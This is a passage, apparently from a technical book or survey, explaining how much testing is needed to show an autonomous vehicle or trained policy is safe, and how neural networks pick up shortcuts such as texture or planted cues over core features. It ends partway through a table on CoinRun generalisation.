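Testing on real roads gives something much closer to the right mix, but it is slow. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the RAND Corporation, worked out how slow. American drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. If R is the probability of driving a mile without a death and C is the required confidence, the number of clean miles is

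n = ln(1 − C) / ln R

With C at 95 per cent this is the rule of three again, and it gives 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. Kalra and Paddock did the same for injuries and crashes, and for two harder questions:

| Miles needed to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
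| a rate no worse than human drivers', if no failure occurs | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| the rate to within 20%, if it equals the human one | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| a rate 20% better than human drivers', with an 80% chance of detecting the difference | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Road testing can therefore settle claims about crashes fairly quickly, but claims about deaths take far longer. Waymo's cars have driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver, enough for most questions about crashes and injuries but not for those about deaths. Simulated miles cost much less. In training, the policies of Cusumano-Towner and colleagues drove more than three times the 275 million miles. But simulating more miles increases n without making the mix of driving situations more realistic.

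Engineers faced this problem long before driverless cars. Littlewood and Strigini discuss a requirement that civil aircraft have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating this would take three billion failure-free hours, or over 340,000 years. Butler and Finelli, working at NASA, also concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that such testing would take too long. They found that models that predict reliability from past failures and repairs do not avoid the need for excessive testing.

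A critic on an engineering mailing list objected that the RAND calculation rested on simplistic assumptions. Strigini (2025) replied in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that its conclusion is right if failure-free miles are the only evidence. He agreed that the assumption that the car and its conditions don't change is "normally wrong", but thought the calculation useful because a claim that fails even under ideal conditions must be overoptimistic.

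Clean miles are seldom the only evidence. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, calculated what earlier confidence is worth. Suppose an assessor is confident to degree θ, before any road test, that the death rate is no higher than some very low target ε. The assessor wants to show that it is below a less demanding limit b. Many detailed beliefs fit that description, so Zhao and colleagues take the least favourable one, in which the remaining doubt sits just above b. After n clean miles, confidence in the limit is then at least

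θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ]

With b set at the human death rate and ε a hundred times lower, an assessor who starts out 90 per cent confident in the target needs 69 million miles without a death to reach 95 per cent confidence that the car is as safe as a human driver. An assessor who starts out 10 per cent confident needs 476 million.

In this example, the difference between strong and weak grounds for confidence is about 400 million miles, which shows how much it can matter that nobody knows what a policy is based on. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the initial 90 per cent could come from simple backup systems, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop, which engineers can verify by conventional methods. A trained network alone offers no such grounds unless someone can work out how it reaches its decisions.

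### Kinds of event that nobody has seen

The cart example assumed that someone knew about carts. Testers also want to know what share of future events will be of kinds they have never recorded. Alan Turing and I. J. Good found a simple estimate, which Good published in 1953. If N₁ kinds have appeared exactly once among n events, about N₁/n of future events will be of unseen kinds.

Suppose a log of 20 driving incidents contains 12 cyclists, five delivery vans, one fallen branch, one loose dog and one broken traffic light. Three kinds appear only once, so the estimated chance that the next incident will be of a new kind is 3/20, or 15 per cent. This is because the branch, the dog and the traffic light would each have been new to someone who had seen only the other 19 incidents, while any of the cyclists or vans would have been familiar. Three of the 20 incidents would have been new in this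 sense, and the next incident should be new about as often.

The estimate depends on how people sort events into kinds. If the testers count the branch and the dog together as "obstacles", only the traffic light appears once and the estimate drops to 5 per cent. Safety depends on which events the policy treats as alike, and a network may respond differently to two obstacles that look equivalent to a person. The policy may also handle an unseen kind well, so an unseen kind is not necessarily a failure. Like the rule of three, the estimate applies only to the mix of events that produced the log. A simulator that draws from a list of 50 common kinds will soon produce each of them many times. The estimate then falls to zero, which is correct for the simulator but doesn't show how often new kinds of events will occur on the road.

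The share of future events that are of unseen kinds shrinks more slowly when the distribution has a heavy tail, meaning that kinds that are each very rare add up to a substantial share of events. With 100 equally common kinds, fewer than 1 in 20,000 future events would be of a new kind after 1,000 events. If instead the second most common kind is a quarter as frequent as the first, the third a ninth, and so on, about 0.7 per cent of events are still of a new kind after 10,000 events and 0.07 per cent after a million. A hundred times as much testing therefore makes events of new kinds only ten times rarer. For a system that handles ten million events a day, 0.07 per cent is 7,000 events a day.

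The reason to expect driving hazards to be heavy-tailed is that they arise from combinations of weather, road layout, objects and people's behaviour. Each further factor multiplies the number of possible situations. Most of these are extremely rare, but there are so many that one or another of them happens often. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from software rather than driving. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. Driving probably follows a similar pattern, but how heavy its tail is has to be measured. A company with a large fleet could do this by tracking how quickly new kinds of incident stop appearing.

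### What a repair does to the numbers

All these calculations apply to a policy that stays the same. When engineers find a failure, they usually retrain the policy, which produces a new one that hasn't been tested on the old cases. This matters more for a network than for most programs, because the same weights are used for many different events, and adjusting them for one event can change the response to others. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a bad repair can do unlimited harm. They see no way to gain confidence in a repair except to run the software for a long time without seeing the repair cause a failure.

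Repairs also bring diminishing returns. In test data that Littlewood and Strigini analysed from a command and control system, the estimated average time to the next failure rose from 289 units after 40 failures to 1,054 units after 130. Total testing time grew from 6,380 units to 74,364 over the same period. Testing almost 12 times as long raised the estimate less than fourfold, because the faults that cause frequent failures show up early and those that remain rarely cause failures.

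Throwing away all the old evidence after each repair would be wasteful. Zhao and colleagues consider a car whose old version has driven 69 million clean miles, enough to show human-level safety under their stronger starting assumption. The new version needs no further miles if the assessor is certain that it is no worse than the old one, about 19 million if the assessor is 99 per cent sure, and about 170 million if the assessor is only 80 per cent sure. The last figure is more than the old version needed because the old version started with 90 per cent confidence that it met a very strict target, whereas the assessor assumes only that the new one is probably no worse than the old.

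Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues made a similar calculation for the same car moving from winter to summer. They assumed 90 per cent confidence that summer is no more dangerous than winter. In their example, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure could replace only about 120 summer ones.

Repeating the same test after a repair creates a different problem, because the result can understate the failure rate. Suppose a policy fails ten times per million events, and a test of a million events finds ten failures. The engineers train the policy on those ten events until it passes them, then repeat the test. If the policy has learned only how to handle those ten events, the repeated test shows no failures and the rule of three gives an upper bound of three per million, but a million new events would still produce about ten failures.

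Repeated testing can mislead even if nobody trains on the failures. A policy that fails three times per million has a 5 per cent chance of passing a fresh million-event test. If engineers try 20 such versions, each on a fresh test, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent. They can correct for this by dividing the 5 per cent among the attempts they plan to make, which for 20 attempts doubles the bound to about 6/n. The correction still works if they reuse one set of test events, provided they learn only that a version failed and stop at the first pass. If they see which events a version failed on, they need a new set.

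### Searching for failures

Random tests mostly cover easy events. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, by Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind (2018), looked for a faster way to find the hard ones. They tested two kinds of trained policy. One drove a car around randomly shaped tracks in a racing simulator and failed if it hit a wall. The other had to keep a simulated human body standing from a random starting pose and failed if the body fell.

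A typical policy trained to stand fell once in 110,000 attempts. A random tester would need about 330,000 attempts, more than the policy's entire training, to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing one fall. A team that tested the policy for less time than it trained it would probably conclude that the policy never fell.

Uesato and colleagues trained a second network to predict, from the track or the pose, how likely the policy was to fail. The finished policy failed too rarely to provide examples, so they trained this network on failures from earlier stages of training, when the policy was weaker. To find a failure, they drew 1,000 random tracks or 10,000 random poses, ran the policy only on the one that the network rated most likely to cause a failure, and repeated this until the policy failed.

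To estimate how often the policy fails, they sampled dangerous starts more often than they would naturally occur and corrected for it afterwards:

p̂ = (1/n) Σ w(x) · c(x)

Here c(x) is 1 if the policy fails from start x and 0 if it does not, and the weight w(x) is the natural frequency of x divided by its frequency in the search. If the search tries a pose 100 times as often as it would normally come up, each fall from that pose counts for a hundredth. The method is called importance sampling. The savings were large:

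| Attempts needed | Driving | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| To find one failure at random (median of five policies) | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| To find one failure with the predictor (median of five policies) | 5 | 33 |
| To estimate the failure rate at random | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| To estimate the failure rate with the predictor | 750 | 15,000 |

The last two rows give the number of attempts needed to estimate the true rate to within a factor of three 95 per cent of the time. The search found failures 27 times faster for driving and 61 times faster for standing, even including the time spent training the predictor.

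Uesato and colleagues also tried replaying every start that had caused a failure during training. This was often much quicker than random testing, but one standing policy no longer fell from any of those starts and still fell from other poses. They then compared 50 versions of a standing policy saved during training. In random tests, 36 of them never fell, so those 36 could not be ranked. Using the guided search, they჻picked a version more than three times as reliable as the one chosen by random testing. The failure rate rose and fell during training, so the last version was not the most reliable.

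Adaptive stress testing looks for the most probable way to make a system fail. In *Speeding up Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lytskjold and Mengshoel describe a search program that disturbs the simulation at each step, for instance by changing another vessel's course. The program scores highly when a likely series of disturbances leads to a collision. If there is no collision, it scores higher for a nearer miss. Researchers have used the method on aircraft collision avoidance, driverless cars and an autonomous ferry. Lytskjold and Mengshoel sped up the ferry tests with networks modelled on those of AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero.

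A search of this kind finds whatever its score rewards. In an early study of a car approaching a pedestrian crossing, most of the "failures" were pedestrians walking into a car that had already stopped. Other researchers later changed the score and found several collisions that were the car's fault.

Better predictors continue to improve such searches. *Surrogate Reloaded* (Montero González, 2025), a bachelor's thesis from Delft, tested a policy that parks a simulated car. With a predictor that accounts for its own uncertainty, the search found 27.8 per cent more failures than with an earlier predictor, and more varied ones, although the new predictor was no better on some standard measures of prediction.

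### When the search finds nothing

A search that finds no flaw is evidence of safety to the extent that it would have found a flaw if there was one. Suppose testers think a policy is as likely as not to have a serious flaw, and their search finds such flaws 90 per cent of the time. If it finds nothing, the probability of a flaw drops from 50 to about 9 per cent. If the search finds only 30 per cent of flaws, the probability drops only to about 41 per cent.

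Testers can measure how often a search succeeds on policies with known flaws, but the unknown flaws may be of a different kind. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on the finished policy failing in ways related to its earlier failures. If the predictor wrongly rates some dangerous starting conditions as safe, the search will seldom try them, and the estimated failure rate will often be too low. Uesato and colleagues suggest running random tests alongside the search, which at most doubles the amount of testing.

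Testers also cannot put the number of searched events into the rule of three, because those events do not follow the natural mix. They can again use the formula 3W/n, where W is now the largest factor by which the search made any kind of event rarer than it naturally is. A search that concentrates on a few suspected weaknesses makes all other kinds of event rarer, so it may be excellent at finding failures but still give a loose bound when it finds none.

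Uesato and colleagues drew all their tracks and poses from the simulator's usual distribution. Their search finds rare failures within that distribution much faster than chance, but it tests nothing outside it. It therefore cannot detect a shortcut that gives the right answer on every event the simulator can produce, like the location rule in the stars-and-moons task. To find where such a shortcut fails, testers have to use events from outside that distribution. Similarly, the opponents that later beat superhuman Go programs had to steer play into positions those programs had rarely encountered.

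## Which rule training picks: theory and planted shortcuts

When several rules pass every test drawn from the training distribution, the one a network learns depends partly on chance, because training starts from random weights, and partly on a systematic tendency to favor some rules over others. Researchers study this tendency by planting an easy cue in the training data and checking whether the network relies on it.

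### Identical training, different models

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data, which comes from the same distribution as the training data but is reserved for testing.

Their simplest example is an epidemic forecast. In a standard model, β is the rate at which an infected person infects others and D is the number of days they stay infectious. Early on, infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, so you can estimate this difference from early case counts, but not β and D separately. A disease with β = 0.3 and D = 10 grows at the same early rate as one with β = 0.7 and D = 2. But the model predicts that the ten-day disease will have 30 per cent of the population infected at its peak, and the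 two-day disease less than 5 per cent. A program that fits the early counts will return one answer or the other depending on where its search began.

D'Amour and colleagues then looked for the same effect in large neural networks. They trained an image classifier called ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, 50 times over. The runs differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes all the random choices in training. They did the same 30 times with a larger model, BiT, which had already learned from 300 million other images. They tested every copy on held-out photographs, on heavily distorted versions of them, and on ObjectNet, a set of familiar objects in unusual settings. The table gives the average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets:

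| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out photographs | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |

The ResNet-50 copies' scores varied more than twenty times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary photographs. A copy's score on ordinary photographs poorly predicted its score on distorted ones. The larger model was much more accurate on every test, but its copies' scores still varied far more on some distorted images than on ordinary photographs.

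In language models, the random seed affected how heavily a model relied on one shortcut, gender stereotypes about professions. D'Amour and colleagues trained five copies of the language model BERT from scratch and adapted each one 20 times to work out whom a pronoun refers to. All 100 models got between 96.0 and 96.5 per cent right. The researchers then tested them on sentences in which the grammar settles the answer but a stereotype about a profession might interfere, and measured how closely each model's links between gender and profession followed the real share of women in each job. The correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. On a second task, judging how similar two sentences are, it ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

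D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from cases where the training data favour the shortcut. One skin-cancer classifier relied on the ink marks that surgeons draw around suspicious spots. Those marks reflect a doctor's judgement, so a model that uses them scores higher on held-out pictures than one that doesn't, and every trained copy would probably learn to use them. In an underspecified task, a sound rule would have scored just as well, but training produced a different one.

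*Predicting is not Understanding* (Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad, 2022) proposes measuring underspecification as a proportion. The measure is the size of the largest set of models that all fit the training and held-out data but disagree with each other on nearly everything outside that data, as a share of all the models a given design can express.

Chance explains why the copies differ, but what they have in common comes from training, which favours some kinds of rule over others. If training picked at random among all the rules that fit, shortcuts would be no more likely than other rules of the same accuracy. A model with only two weights shows how this preference arises.

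### A worked example

Suppose every example has a label y, either +1 or −1, and two features. The core feature has size 1 and always agrees with the label, so it equals y. The spurious cue has size 3 and agrees with the label 90 per cent of the time, so it is 3y in nine cases out of ten and −3y in the tenth. The model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results to get a score s:

s = w_core · x_core + w_cue · x_cue

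It assigns the label +1 a probability of 1/(1 + e^−s), a method called logistic regression. The core feature alone would give perfect accuracy, and the cue alone would give 90 per cent.

For the usual loss, gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to

average of [ (probability given to the wrong label) × y × x ]

where x is the feature that the weight multiplies. Both weights start at zero, so the model gives the wrong label a probability of ½ on every example. The size of the first step therefore depends only on each feature's average product with the label. For the core feature this is 1. For the cue it is 3 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 2.4. After one update the weight on the cue is 2.4 times the weight on the core feature, and because the cue is also three times as large, it contributes 7.2 times as much to the score. When the two features conflict, the cue decides the answer, and the answer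 is wrong.

A cue's reliability matters little at this stage. Its size counts twice, once in the weight and once in the score, so after the first update a cue of size 3 would outweigh a core feature that always agreed with the label, even if the cue agreed with it only 56 per cent of the time.

The conflicting examples gradually correct this. As the model becomes confident on the 90 per cent of examples where both features agree, the probability it gives to the wrong label there shrinks, and so does their influence on the weights. On the other 10 per cent the model is confidently wrong, so they keep almost their full influence. They push the cue's weight down and the core weight up. With a step size of 0.1, training goes roughly as follows:

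| Updates | Core weight | Cue weight | Score for the right label when the features agree | Score for the right label when they conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.4 | −0.3 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 1.8 | −1.2 |
| 50 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 2.6 | −0.8 |
| 200 | 2.2 | 0.42 | 3.5 | 0.9 |
| 1,000 | 4.0 | 0.37 | 5.1 | 2.9 |

A negative score means a wrong answer. The model gets every conflicting example wrong until shortly before the hundredth update and every one right from then on. Stopping training at 50 updates would produce a model that was right 90 per cent of the time but relied on the wrong feature.

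The rarer the conflicts, the longer the correction takes. It needs roughly fifteen times as many updates if the cue agrees 99 per cent of the time, and it never happens if the cue always agrees. In that case, both weights grow in a fixed ratio of 1 to 3 throughout training, and the cue contributes nine times as much to the score as the core feature. The training loss falls towards zero, and no example ever reduces the cue's weight. This happened in the stars-and-moons task, where position and shape never disagreed.

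*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) derives a similar condition for linear models: the cue dominates early learning if

cue strength × (2 × agreement − 1) > core strength

With the numbers above, the comparison is 3 × 0.8 = 2.4 against 1. In simulations that varied the strengths and the rate of agreement, the model's behaviour changed where the formula predicted.

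### Why more data sometimes helps

Researchers call the underlying process gradient starvation. Once one feature has made the model confident on most examples, few errors remain from which it could learn anything else. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) uses this to explain why image classifiers that come to rely on coarse patterns of light and dark may never learn the fine detail. It also describes a rival explanation, the volume hypothesis, which is that simple rules may occupy far more of the space of possible weights than complex ones, so almost any search would find them first. In support, some researchers found that training methods without gradients also favour simple rules.

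*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar, 2026) describes the choice of rule as a search for the shortest message that conveys a data set's labels. The message describes a rule and then lists corrections to its predictions. A complicated rule takes more bits to describe but may need fewer corrections. For instance, correcting a cue that is right 90 per cent of the time takes about 0.47 bits per label. If a perfect rule takes 1,000 bits more to describe than the cue, it produces the shorter message once there are more than about 2,100 examples. If the cue is always right, it needs no corrections, so the more complicated rule produces a longer message however many examples there are.

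In this account, more data helps only when it includes enough exceptions to the shortcut. More data can also hurt if it makes a complicated but unreliable cue worth describing. Kasetty and colleagues tested the account on a partly artificial data set and found that, as predicted, the features their networks relied on changed with the amount of data.

The training method also affects which rule a network learns. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares plain gradient descent with Muon, a newer method that learns different features at more even rates. The task was to recognise handwritten digits in pictures that each had an extra pixel giving away the answer. Plain gradient descent favoured whichever feature was more prominent, so it did better than Muon when the pixel was faint and it concentrated on the digit, but worse when the pixel was bright and it concentrated on that instead.

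### Simplicity bias

The worked example made the core feature easy to use, because a single weight was enough. Real core features, such as the shape of an animal, take many layers to compute. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, studied what happens when one feature is harder to compute than another.

They measured the simplicity of a feature by the number of straight cuts needed to separate the two classes with it. If positive examples lie on one side of a point and negative ones on the other, one cut is enough. If the classes alternate in five bands along a line, it takes four. To find out which features a trained network used, they shuffled one feature at a time between examples, which broke its link with the label and left everything else unchanged. The network does not depend on that feature if accuracy stays the same, and depends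 on nothing else if accuracy drops to 50 per cent.

In one experiment, a one-cut feature and 249 five-band features each predicted the label perfectly. The network used only the one-cut feature. Shuffling the other 249 all at once did not change how well it told the classes apart.

Shah and colleagues found the same thing with pictures. They stacked a handwritten digit on top of a photograph, pairing every 0 with a car and every 1 with a truck. Four well-known image networks learned to label these pairs perfectly, and all four ignored the photograph. One of them reached 95.4 per cent accuracy when trained on the photographs alone, so the networks were capable of using them.

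Shah and colleagues also made the simple feature right only 95 per cent of the time, while the complex features were always right. The networks still relied on the simple feature alone and scored about 95 per cent on new examples. Networks of the same design trained without the simple feature learned the complex ones from the same number of examples and scored 100 per cent.

This seems to contradict the worked example, in which the exceptions eventually corrected the model. The networks' accuracy on the training examples was between 98.4 and 99.9 per cent, which is more than the simple feature could provide, so they had evidently fitted many of the exceptions individually, in ways that did not carry over to new cases. This may explain the difference, because exceptions that a large network has memorised no longer push it towards the better rule. A model with two weights cannot memorise exceptions,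 so it can only get them right by using the core feature.

Shah and colleagues proved a version of their result for networks with one hidden layer, and *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) later gave a more general definition and proof for such networks. But the experiments used artificial features that were sharply divided into very simple and awkwardly complex ones, and Shah and colleagues only conjecture that the effect is as extreme in ordinary data.

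### Predictive and available

Simplicity is only one property that can make a cue easy to use. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's predictivity (how often it indicates the right label) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it). A feature can be more available because it is larger, appears in more places, or takes fewer steps to compute.

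Hermann and colleagues generated data with two features and controlled how often each was right and how available it was. Some reliance on a feature is reasonable if it carries information, so they compared every network with the statistically best classifier for the same data and counted only the excess reliance as bias. When both features were right 90 per cent of the time, the networks relied more on the more available one. When that feature was right only 85 per cent of the time but was 64 times as large as the other, the networks still relied on it too much, and deeper networks did so more strongly.

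Linear models showed almost no bias, even though the worked example above is linear. The bias depends on how long training lasts and whether the classes overlap. In Hermann and colleagues' data, no rule could separate the classes perfectly. A linear model then has a single best set of weights, and making a feature larger only makes its best weight smaller. So a feature's size affects the early updates but not the final result.

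Hermann and colleagues derived an approximate formula for a simple nonlinear network, in which the network depends most on the feature with the largest a × μ, where a is the feature's size and μ measures how far apart the feature places the two classes. By this formula, the network depends more on a cue that is right 85 per cent of the time than on a core feature that is right 90 per cent of the time once the cue is about a quarter larger.

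They found the same pattern in more realistic pictures. When a picture contained a circle and a square whose colours both indicated the label, a network relied on whichever object covered more pixels, even if its colour was the less reliable guide. They also used Waterbirds, a data set of birds pasted on to land or water backgrounds. The bird was a 99 per cent reliable guide to the label. As they made the background more reliable, accuracy on birds with the "wrong" background fell much further than it would have for the best possible classifier. Enlarging the bird, removing parts of the background or taking away the background's colour reduced the problem.

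The two properties are not entirely independent. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) measured availability in trained networks and found that it rose when the cue agreed with the label more often. The distinction still matters, because a network may not use the most reliable feature even when the training set is large. In a photograph of an animal, the background usually covers more pixels than the animal does, so by this account it has an advantage apart from how well it predicts the label.

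### Texture and shape

The best-known evidence about which cues image classifiers use came from Geirhos and others in 2018. They took networks trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs and tested them on pictures in which a program had combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as the shape of a cat with the skin of an elephant. People nearly always named the shape. According to *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025), a standard ResNet-50 classifies by texture in 70 to 80 per cent of trials.

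Many researchers concluded that such networks recognise objects by texture, but later work has found serious problems with the test. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, point out that it reports only a ratio:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

A network that recognises 8 per cent of the shapes and 2 per cent of the textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80 and 20 per cent. Many of the pictures are also hard to recognise. When Kim and colleagues let standard convolutional networks choose from all their usual labels, the networks named the shape in 4 per cent of the pictures and the texture in 21 per cent. People often disagreed with each other about the textures. On a cleaner set of pictures, each containing only a shape or only a texture, the networks recognised 63 per cent of the textures and 46 per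 cent of the shapes, a much smaller ratio.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, add that the texture filled the whole picture, including the background, which gave it an advantage in area. Human participants had answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* reports that removing the texture from the background raised the networks' shape scores as much as special training against texture had.

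Burgert and colleagues avoided conflicts altogether. They removed one kind of information at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. Smoothing the picture removed texture. Cutting it into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffling the pieces disrupted the overall shape, and a 6 × 6 grid disrupted the shape of the parts as well. The table shows the share of the original accuracy that each retained:

| | Overall shape disrupted | Shape of parts disrupted | Texture removed | Colour removed |
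|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ConvNeXtV2, a newer convolutional network | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| CLIP, trained on images with captions | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The basic ResNet-50 was most sensitive to the shapes of small parts, which suggests that it did not depend mainly on texture. The two ResNet-50 rows have the same architecture, so the improvement between them must come from training. Burgert and colleagues admit that some of it may be an artefact, because modern training alters pictures in ways that resemble the test's alterations. CLIP nevertheless comes close to people in every column.

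The networks that Burgert and colleagues trained on medical images relied more on colour, while those trained on aerial and satellite images relied more on texture. Texture may well be part of the core feature that distinguishes a field from a housing estate.

Current vision-language models continue the trend towards shape. *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting* (2026) reports that they favour shape more than the vision networks inside them do, and that the wording of a prompt can shift the balance. But they also tend to answer from what is usually true rather than from the picture. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) tested six of them on pictures of objects in the wrong colour, such as a purple banana. On clear pictures, the models reported the colour shown 64 to 79 per cent of the time. As the researchers removed colour from the pictures, five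 of the six relied more on the object's usual colour. Relying on expectation is sensible when the evidence is weak, but it also produced some errors when the evidence was clear.

### Where the cue enters the network

A network that relies on a shortcut may have failed to learn the core feature, or it may have learned the feature but not used it. In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) designed an experiment to distinguish these cases. They planted a small handwritten digit in the corner of each photograph, and the digit matched the photograph's category in nearly all the training data. They also used the backgrounds in Waterbirds and a set of portraits in which hair colour correlated with gender.

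When the digit cue was in 127 of every 128 training pictures, the error rate on pictures with random digits rose from 4.3 to 25.3 per cent for ResNet-18, a convolutional network, and from 7.2 to 52.4 per cent for VGG-11, an older one. It rose less for a small vision transformer (3.4 to 17.5 per cent) and for ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network (1.9 to 11.6 per cent). When the cue was in only 15 of every 16 pictures, the increases were less than half as large.

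Tsoy and Konstantinov then divided each network into six blocks of layers and trained two versions together. The versions shared some blocks. The other blocks learned from pictures with the cue in one version and from clean pictures, without the cue, in the other. If early blocks trained with the cue cause later blocks to make errors even when the later blocks learn from clean pictures, the early blocks have lost some of the core feature. If later blocks trained with the cue make fewer errors when the early blocks learned from clean pictures, early blocks trained with the cue were helping to pass it along.

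They conclude that the shallow layers mostly encode the cue and the deep layers mostly forget the core feature. No single block was responsible for either. "Shallow" is a loose description, because the fourth of ResNet-18's six blocks contributed most to encoding the digit, and on the portraits the fifth block contributed most in all four networks.

The forgetting was concentrated at the end of the network. In ResNet-18, training only the last layer on clean pictures removed about three-quarters of the extra errors that the digit had caused. The earlier blocks must therefore have kept much of the information about the photographed object, even though the full network was not using it. These networks had already been trained on ImageNet, so they did not have to learn the core features from scratch. A network trained with the shortcut from the start may retain less.

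Some architectures resist planted cues better than others, but the ranking changes with the experiment. Suhail, Goel and Sethi (2026) found in *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers (Student Abstract)* that convolutional networks resisted the cues best when they learned in small steps, and that vision transformers, especially those with no information about position, almost entirely ignored the real content of the image. Yet in Tsoy and Konstantinov's experiment, planted cues harmed the vision transformer less than they harmed two of the three convolutional networks.

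### Planted cues in language models

Language models start a new task with far more general knowledge than an untrained image classifier, which might protect them from learning shortcuts. *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement* (Singh, 2026) tested this on two small models, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B, using the task of classifying sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. In a chosen share of the training examples, Singh put negative sentences in capital letters and positive ones in lower case.

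When trained without a planted cue, Llama classified 93.2 per cent of ordinary sentences correctly. When 99 per cent of the training examples carried the cue, its accuracy on ordinary sentences fell to 49.0 per cent, about the same as guessing. Gemma's fell from 91.8 to 60.2 per cent. Both models still classified sentences with the cue almost perfectly.

The damage grew unevenly. Llama was more accurate on sentences with the cue than on ordinary ones, by 14.4 points when 90 per cent of the training examples had the cue, 17.8 points at 95 per cent, and about 51 points at 99 per cent. The worked example suggests a jump near the top, because the correction depends on examples that the cue does not explain, and at 99 per cent almost none are left.

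The size of Llama's fall is uncertain. In a later comparison at the same 99 per cent ratio, Llama scored 69.6 per cent after ordinary training, over 20 points above its earlier result, while Gemma's result hardly changed. Singh used a single random seed throughout. D'Amour and colleagues found that the seed alone can change how much a model relies on a shortcut, so a dependable figure would need several runs.

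Other cues did less harm. Singh marked positive sentences "Speaker 1" and negative ones "Speaker 2", and at 99 per cent Gemma still classified 84.2 per cent of unmarked sentences correctly. The models represented the label, since Singh could easily read it from their internal activity. A cue can therefore be easy to detect without dominating the decision, which availability alone does not explain.

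Singh also tested a cue that occurs naturally, the number of words two sentences share, in a task where the model decides whether one sentence follows from the other. Singh selected training examples so that the cue was right 99 per cent of the time, without altering any sentences. Llama then scored 95.8 per cent where word overlap gave the right answer and 81.1 per cent on a balanced set. This gap is smaller than the one capital letters produced and probably more realistic, although Singh still chose the 99 per cent ratio.

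### How often do real data contain such cues?

Planted-cue experiments establish cause and effect well. The researchers choose the cue and how often it appears and keep everything else the same, so a fall in accuracy must be due to the cue. But because the cue is planted, the results can't show how often natural training data contain one that is as strong and as easy to learn. Collections of film reviews, for example, rarely contain a capital-letter rule that holds in 99 per cent of cases. The experiments show how likely a network is to take a shortcut when one is present, but the overall risk also depends on how often shortcuts are present.

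Some natural data sets do contain such a shortcut. *When Benchmarks Mislead* (Haroon, 2026) describes a collection of Urdu news articles in which the fake ones averaged 117 words and the real ones 35. A language model trained on this collection did well on held-out articles from it. But when tested on a second collection, half real and half fake, with articles averaging about 165 words, the model classified 99.7 per cent of them as fake. Length is the obvious explanation, though the collections also differed in subject, with more politics in the first and more cricket and film in the second.

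Haroon used six collections of fake news and sarcasm data and counted the words in each class. Only the Urdu collection had such an extreme difference in length. In two others, one class was about a third longer than the other, and in the remaining three the lengths were nearly equal. Six collections and one cue are too few to estimate how common natural shortcuts are.

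## Policies moved from the simulator to changed worlds and real robots

The planted cues were in still pictures and sentences. Researchers can observe more with a policy that acts, because they can see how it behaves when they change the world around it or move it from the simulator to a real robot.

### How many levels are enough

When a program generates a video game's levels, researchers can train a policy on a fixed number of levels and then test it on new ones. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues built CoinRun for this purpose in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). A character starts at the left of each level, must get past obstacles that kill it on contact, and earns a reward only for reaching a coin at the right end.

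They trained two convolutional networks, one small and one deeper, on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels. They also trained both on an unlimited supply, from which a policy met about two million levels. Every policy practised for the same number of steps. The table shows the share of levels each one completed:

| Levels in training | Small network, practised levels | Small network, new levels | Deeper network, practised levels | Deeper network, new levels |
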